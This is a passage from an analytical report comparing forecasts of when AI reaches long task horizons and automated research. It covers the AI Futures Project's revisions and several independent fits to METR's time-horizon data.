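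The agreement between the three methods is much weaker evidence that the date is right. The same people chose the inputs for all three, which also share a model of growth in effective compute. All three also depend on the same period of rapid progress, which lengthened time horizons, made coding tools more useful and brought in customers. If that period was unusual, all three forecasts are too early. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they acknowledged that they might have leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs.

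Statistics gives a sense of how much this matters. If three estimates are equally uncertain and each pair has errors with correlation ρ, averaging them multiplies the typical error by

√((1 + 2ρ)/3)

Averaging the three methods would reduce the error to 58% of a single estimate's if their errors were independent, but only to 93% if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. Nobody has measured the correlation, but the methods have so much in common that they provide far less information than three separate forecasts would.

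### How fast reality ran against *AI 2027*

The project also tests its forecasts by comparing events with the *AI 2027* scenario. In February 2026 it graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, and in April it estimated that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. By August its estimate was 70–90%. At 75%, the 16 months from the scenario's starting point to August 2026 would have brought as much progress as the scenario's first 12 months.

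To turn the pace into a date, the AI Futures Project stretches the scenario's timetable. It counts from April 2025 (2025.25) and puts the scenario's AC at the start of 2027:

AC date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25)/pace

| Pace relative to *AI 2027* | AC date |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | early 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 |
| 75% | mid-2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 |

The April update gave 2028 for a pace of 65%, a little later than this formula gives. It may have used a slightly later milestone, such as the scenario's superhuman coder, which arrives in March 2027.

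Some of the increase from 65% comes from changes in the grading. In August the project dropped benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and computing predictions for late 2025, and it began to estimate uplift separately for public and internal models. The measures behind the average also vary widely. Uplift was much further behind the scenario than most other measures, partly because the forecasters now think AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed. Public concern about AI had barely risen in the survey they used. In the scenario, China merges its leading AI projects in mid-2026, but this had not happened.

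Stretching the timetable assumes that the rest of the scenario will unfold in the same way, only more slowly. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up its own development through 2026 and early 2027, so the method includes that acceleration without requiring a separate estimate of a growth factor or research speedup. Progress that ran at 75% of the scenario's pace during the early, slower part could later fall much further behind if AI helps researchers less than the scenario assumes.

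### The November revision

By autumn, evidence about AI's effect on research had moved the dates again. METR had found that Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. They put this speedup five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

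Even under Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of so large a speedup by November was less than 4%. All the forecasters now expected an SAR in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Lifland's previous median for the SAR was around 2030. The SAR comes after the AC, so a 2027 median also implies an AC by then, at least two years earlier than his August date.

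The update used several methods to date the SAR:

| Method | SAR date |
| --- | --- |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of labour uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending how much each capability point adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

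None of the first four methods uses METR's time horizons, so a dispute about the growth factor would not change their results. Their main weakness is that they depend on recent estimates of research speed. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the speedup from AI could be anywhere from 1.24 to 2.6 times.

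The February 2027 date is especially uncertain because it comes from a small and unusual group of simulations. Filtering is reasonable if the model is sound and the true inputs are extreme, but if the model is wrong, the remaining simulations may match the measured speedup for the wrong reasons and predict the following months badly. Lifland and colleagues examined several possible faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required AI's speedup to have been only 1.2 in May, the SAR came later because the remaining simulations had slower growth.

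*Quickly, There's No Time*, a response to the update, agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. It warned that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. It also argued that forecasters should have taken AI companies' accounts of their progress more seriously months before, which would mean that much of November's sudden revision was a delayed response to existing evidence.

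## Independent fits and their dates

Forecasters outside METR and the AI Futures Project have fitted their own curves to METR's time horizons. Their dates for month-long tasks range from 2026 to the late 2030s, and one curve never reaches a month. Most of the fits use the same few dozen measurements, so they differ much more in method than in evidence.

### titotal's six curves

titotal ended the June 2025 critique of *AI 2027* with six curves for the 80% horizon, each with a story to justify it. All six arguably fit METR's data if the storyteller may explain away the awkward points. The table gives the dates at which they reach Jurkovic's required horizon (1.5 work-months) and Lifland's (10 work-years).

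| Curve | Assumption | 1.5 work-months | 10 work-years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperexponential | Recent pace, each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* | Jurkovic's medians, each doubling 10% shorter, plus a research speedup | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| New normal | Constant doublings at the pace since 2024 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Pace rises slowly, as in the data since 2019 | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
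| METR's trend | Constant doublings at the pace since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | S-shaped curve that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

People who believe the hyperexponential story dismiss the oldest models because their horizons were too short to be meaningful. People who believe the "new normal" story also ignore those models, because they think training for long sequences of actions, or step-by-step reasoning, moved AI onto a faster trend. METR's trend includes every model, and on this view the recent speedup may be noise. In the "last gasp" story, companies exploit the latest advances for another year or two and then get stuck.

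Two of the curves assume a constant doubling time, but their dates differ by about four years at the shorter horizon and six at the longer one, so that assumption alone doesn't determine the date. In the hyperexponential case, with a current doubling time of about 3.5 months and a growth factor of 0.8, the horizon becomes infinite after 17.5 months. The two horizon requirements therefore give the same date after rounding, even though they differ 83-fold.

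Measurements have since ruled out the earliest dates. Two of the curves had predicted an 80% horizon of 240 hours for about May 2026, but the 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon that month ended at 55 hours. The last-gasp curve is harder to rule out. The best 50% horizon passed 10 hours in February 2026, but titotal's 10-hour ceiling applies to 80% horizons, which are several times shorter, and titotal chose that number arbitrarily.

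titotal endorsed none of the six and offered no seventh. Any forecast of titotal's own would also be shaky, the critique explained, and naming precise years would make people overconfident and leave them unprepared for something stranger. titotal also didn't fully accept three assumptions that most of the curves share: that current trends will continue, that a superhuman coder is possible soon, and that METR's horizons are a reasonable measure of progress. The critique recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and warned against actions that would backfire badly if the forecast were wrong.

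Some readers thought this left people with too little to act on. One replied that it is hard to make robust plans without a vague idea of how likely each future is, and pointed out that titotal hadn't given a probability of AGI by 2030. Another read the critique as a case for using many simple models together, including some in which growth slows or stops, and giving the *AI 2027* model very little weight. METR's data provide little basis for choosing those weights.

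### Why close fits give distant dates

Elsewhere in the critique titotal fitted two upward-bending curves, each with three parameters, to the same data. In one, doublings start at 4.6 months and each takes 8.4% less time than the last. The other is the quadexp curve,

horizon = 9.5 minutes × 2^(2.17t + 0.1t²)

where t is the number of years since April 2025. On this curve the horizon doubles 2.17 times a year at first, and that rate rises by 0.2 every year. The next table, calculated from titotal's parameters, shows the 80% horizon on both.

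| Date | Each doubling 8.4% shorter | Quadexp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2020 | 1.7 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| April 2025 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| April 2026 | 66 minutes | 46 minutes |
| April 2027 | 15 hours | 4 hours |
| April 2028 | 4 work-months | 27 hours |
| April 2029 | 800 work-years | 5 work-weeks |

The two curves agree for past years because the pace of progress roughly doubles between 2020 and 2025 on both. After that, the rate on the quadexp curve rises to only 2.8 doublings a year by April 2028, while on the other curve it reaches seven. That other curve gets to 1.5 work-months in January 2028, almost a year and a half before quadexp, and to 10 work-years that October, two and a half years before quadexp.

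A year after the fit, the predictions were still only half a doubling apart, which is less than the error in a single METR measurement. They don't separate clearly until 2027. By then the steeper curve implies 50% horizons of several work-weeks, well beyond the 16 hours at which METR's 2025 and early 2026 tasks stop being reliable.

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* ran into the same problem with newer data and a more elaborate analysis. It re-fitted the Time Horizon 1.1 results, including GPT-5.2, with a Bayesian model that estimates both the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI system. The four shapes it tried for the growth of the horizon fitted equally well: linear on a logarithmic scale (a constant doubling time), quadratic (the same family as quadexp), a power law, and one that levels off.

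The linear version gave a 95% interval of June 2031 to October 2033 for reaching a horizon of 125 years, Lifland's later requirement for an automated coder. The quadratic version gave July 2028 to March 2032. The midpoints are a little over two years apart. The quadratic interval is wider because the extra parameter has a large effect on the extrapolated dates and very little on the fit.

According to its title, the post also found that METR's 80% horizons were off by an order of magnitude. If the doubling time is constant at four to seven months, a tenfold error in the horizons shifts every date by 13 to 23 months. This correction is serious but smaller than the gap between the midpoints for the two shapes.

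Korenblit responded to the post with his own fits, including one of two straight lines joined at a bend. The bend fell in early 2024, and the second line was more than seven times as steep as the first. In a comparison that weights models by how well they predict, the bent line got 64% of the weight and a single straight line got 36%. Korenblit called this a lean towards the bend, not a clear win. If the bent line is right, the appropriate forecast resembles titotal's "new normal", which has a short, constant doubling time.

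Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on multiple measures, including METR's 50% horizon. But the acceleration so far is compatible with a single bend in the trend, quadexp, or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty for AI rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, except in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. On the longer tasks in METR's set, each doubling of length therefore adds about the same difficulty. If AI ability rises steadily, this favours a constant doubling time over a shrinking one. But METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, so this is weak evidence about tasks of weeks or months, where Lifland expected doublings to become substantially easier. Nguyen and Fithian left release dates out of their models and didn't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially so far.

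### Curves that level off

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) makes the most direct case for an S-shaped curve. It splits progress into two parts, the capability of base models and the gains from training them to reason, and fits a separate curve to each. Growth along an S-curve is fastest at the inflection point and slows afterwards. The paper puts the inflection point for base models just after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. On this account, reasoning drove most of the improvement after that, but it will reach its own inflection point in the near future, and capabilities will later plateau.

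Of the three versions the paper compared, the S-shaped one had by far the lowest error. The paper doesn't claim that its curve beats METR's exponential on the same test, because the two fits minimise different kinds of error. The larger problem is that the plateau depends on an inflection point that hadn't happened yet.

Some algebra shows how little the data can reveal at that stage. If the horizon itself follows a standard S-curve with ceiling C,

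horizon = C/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

then its early part is almost the exponential C·e^(k(t − t₀)). The S-curve falls below that exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling it is 10% lower, which nobody could detect in METR's data. Only at half the ceiling, at the inflection point, is it a full doubling lower, about the size of METR's error from task selection. By then the horizon can double only once more.

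titotal gave a practical example from the *AI 2027* forecast's S-curve for RE-Bench scores, whose ceiling Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen themselves. When titotal let the data choose the ceiling, the fit put AI systems almost at their maximum score already, which titotal didn't believe. The same fit would never have reached the forecast's target.

METR's measurements since February 2026, and its finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up, are evidence against an early plateau. The trend could still level off later, but a fit to past horizons can't predict when.

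### If computing power grows more slowly

A plateau is an extreme case of doublings taking longer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gave a specific reason for a milder slowdown. The paper is only partly independent of METR, because Becker works there and co-wrote METR's original paper, but its dates are very different from METR's.

The model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and better algorithms come from experiments, which need computing power. If ideas get harder to find at a steady rate, algorithmic progress settles into a constant ratio to the growth of computing power. Both computing power and time horizons grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this Whitfill and colleagues derive that

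future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

with all growth rates on a logarithmic scale. Halving the growth rate of computing power doubles the doubling time, from seven months to 14.

As a check, the researchers looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share nearly the same algorithms. The horizon should then follow a straight line against training compute on log-log axes, and it roughly did over about four orders of magnitude, with a slope of about 0.45. At that slope, doubling the horizon without better algorithms takes about 4.6 times as much training compute. The researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks and didn't consider the evidence decisive.

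The researchers based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing power. These stay close to the historical trend until about 2028 and then grow more slowly, and the researchers held growth at the 2029–2030 rate from then on. The projected date for a one-month horizon at 50% success moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the date is seven years later than on the simple trend, in about 2037 or 2038. A one-week horizon at 50% success is delayed by only two years.

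The delays differ because only doublings after the slowdown take longer. If a milestone needs n doublings, s of which come before the slowdown, and the doubling time then rises from T₁ to T₂,

delay = (n − s)(T₂ − T₁)

Going from one-week to one-month tasks takes two doublings and adds two years to the delay. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% takes two or more additional doublings and adds another three years to the delay. After the slowdown, each doubling therefore takes at least a year longer than the seven months it took before.

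The test data also levelled off slightly at high compute. When the researchers allowed for this, the projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. They therefore treat their main result as a lower bound on the delay if returns to compute are falling. It is an upper bound if returns are rising, as they would be if each doubling of the horizon needed less effective compute than the one before.

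The slowdown's effect now depends on how fast horizons grow before it starts. At 131 days per doubling, Claude Opus 4.5's successors reach a one-month horizon in September 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown, so a slowdown in 2028 can't delay that milestone. A one-year horizon would arrive around the end of 2028 and could still be delayed. The recent pace is also a problem for the model, because if horizon growth sped up while computing power kept to its trend, the two aren't simply proportional.

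The assumption that most favours late dates is that research labour, whether human or AI, does not limit algorithmic progress. Accounting for human researchers changes the result little, because halving the growth of computing power then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Accounting for AI researchers could change it a great deal, but the paper explicitly excludes a feedback loop in which AI systems improve software ever faster without more hardware. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's November 2026 estimate that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast.

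Peter Wildeford, who has a strong record in forecasting competitions, also left research automation out of his model. He built the model in response to METR's paper, which he discussed in his April 2025 post *Forecaster reacts*, and he allowed doublings to get either easier or harder. With Lifland's April 2025 inputs, leaving out the research speedup delays the superhuman coder by at least a year and a half, so forecasters can agree on the growth factor and still publish dates years apart.

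### Forecasts from the recent pace

Other outside forecasters kept the doubling time constant, or nearly constant, but disagreed about its current length. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used 170 days. At that rate, the 50% horizon would grow from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to two work-weeks around the start of 2028. The post described a one-month horizon at 80% success as unlikely by then, and at the same rate it would come in mid-to-late 2029. Most paths to fully automated AI research before 2028 would therefore require a breakthrough large enough to break the trend.

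By spring 2026 Redwood Research was using a doubling time of about three and a half months for 2025. If the projection again starts from GPT-5 and the doubling time stays constant, that change alone moves the projected date for a one-month horizon at 50% success from mid-2028 to mid-2027.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after Time Horizon 1.1 came out, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Those rates correspond to doublings every 3.6 and 7.6 months. Like Kokotajlo in December 2025, the post predicted that the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning would run out, and that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Even so, it cited the current rate as evidence for a median AGI date three years away, in about early 2029.

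Such a return would delay longer horizons more. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon, tenfold annual growth gives a one-month horizon in May 2027 and a one-year horizon in June 2028. If the slower pace returns at the start of 2027, the one-month horizon moves back five months, to October 2027, and the one-year horizon moves back about 19 months, to early 2030.

*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* took a much more sceptical view of METR's original trend. The post argued that a straight line on METR's chart pointed to human-level AI between mid-2030 and 2040, and that people were wrong to treat the paper as support for dates before 2030. In 2026 its author added a note saying that this looked mistaken.

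A fitted trend also depends on which models are included. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends a constant-doubling trend in 80% horizons to the end of 2030 using only ten of the 32 models in METR's data, all ten from OpenAI. Four of them are versions of GPT-4. A line through one company's models, some of which weren't the best available at the time, may have a different slope from a line through the leading model at each date.

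### Which dates are comparable

The next table puts the main results side by side. The 80% date for Whitfill and colleagues is calculated from their seven-year delay.

| Fit | Doubling times | Milestone | Success rate | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redwood Research (2025) | Constant, 170 days | 2 work-weeks | 50% | start of 2028 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, simple trend | Constant, 7 months | 1 work-month | 50% | 2029 |
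| Whitfill and colleagues, slower compute | Lengthening after about 2028 | 1 work-month | 50% | 2033 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, slower compute | Lengthening after about 2028 | 1 work-month | 80% | 2037 or 2038 |
| titotal, new normal | Constant, pace since 2024 | 1.5 work-months | 80% | mid-2027 |
| titotal, quadexp | Slowly shrinking | 1.5 work-months | 80% | mid-2029 |
| titotal, METR's trend | Constant, pace since 2019 | 1.5 work-months | 80% | 2031 |
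| Bayesian re-fit, linear | Constant | 125 years | not in its summary | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Bayesian re-fit, quadratic | Shrinking | 125 years | not in its summary | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Constant, then longer | AGI | none | about early 2029 |
| *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* | Constant | human-level AI | none | mid-2030 to 2040 |

Dates for the same horizon and success rate can be compared directly, and they differ because of the assumed doubling times. Dates for different horizons or success rates need converting first. For example, titotal gives 2031 for METR's trend, while Whitfill and colleagues give 2029. But titotal's milestone is half a doubling longer and requires 80% success, which adds two or more doublings. At seven months per doubling, these additions account for the whole gap.

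The two dates for AGI and human-level AI can't be converted in this way, because neither follows from a stated time horizon. The 125-year dates also depend on what each model holds constant. With constant doublings, the Bayesian re-fit's 95% interval for reaching that horizon ends in late 2033, while a reader who set the growth factor to 1 in the AI Futures Project's December model got 2042. The re-fit holds the calendar time per doubling constant, whereas the December model holds the effective compute per doubling constant. Effective compute grows more slowly as companies run short of money, chips and researchers.
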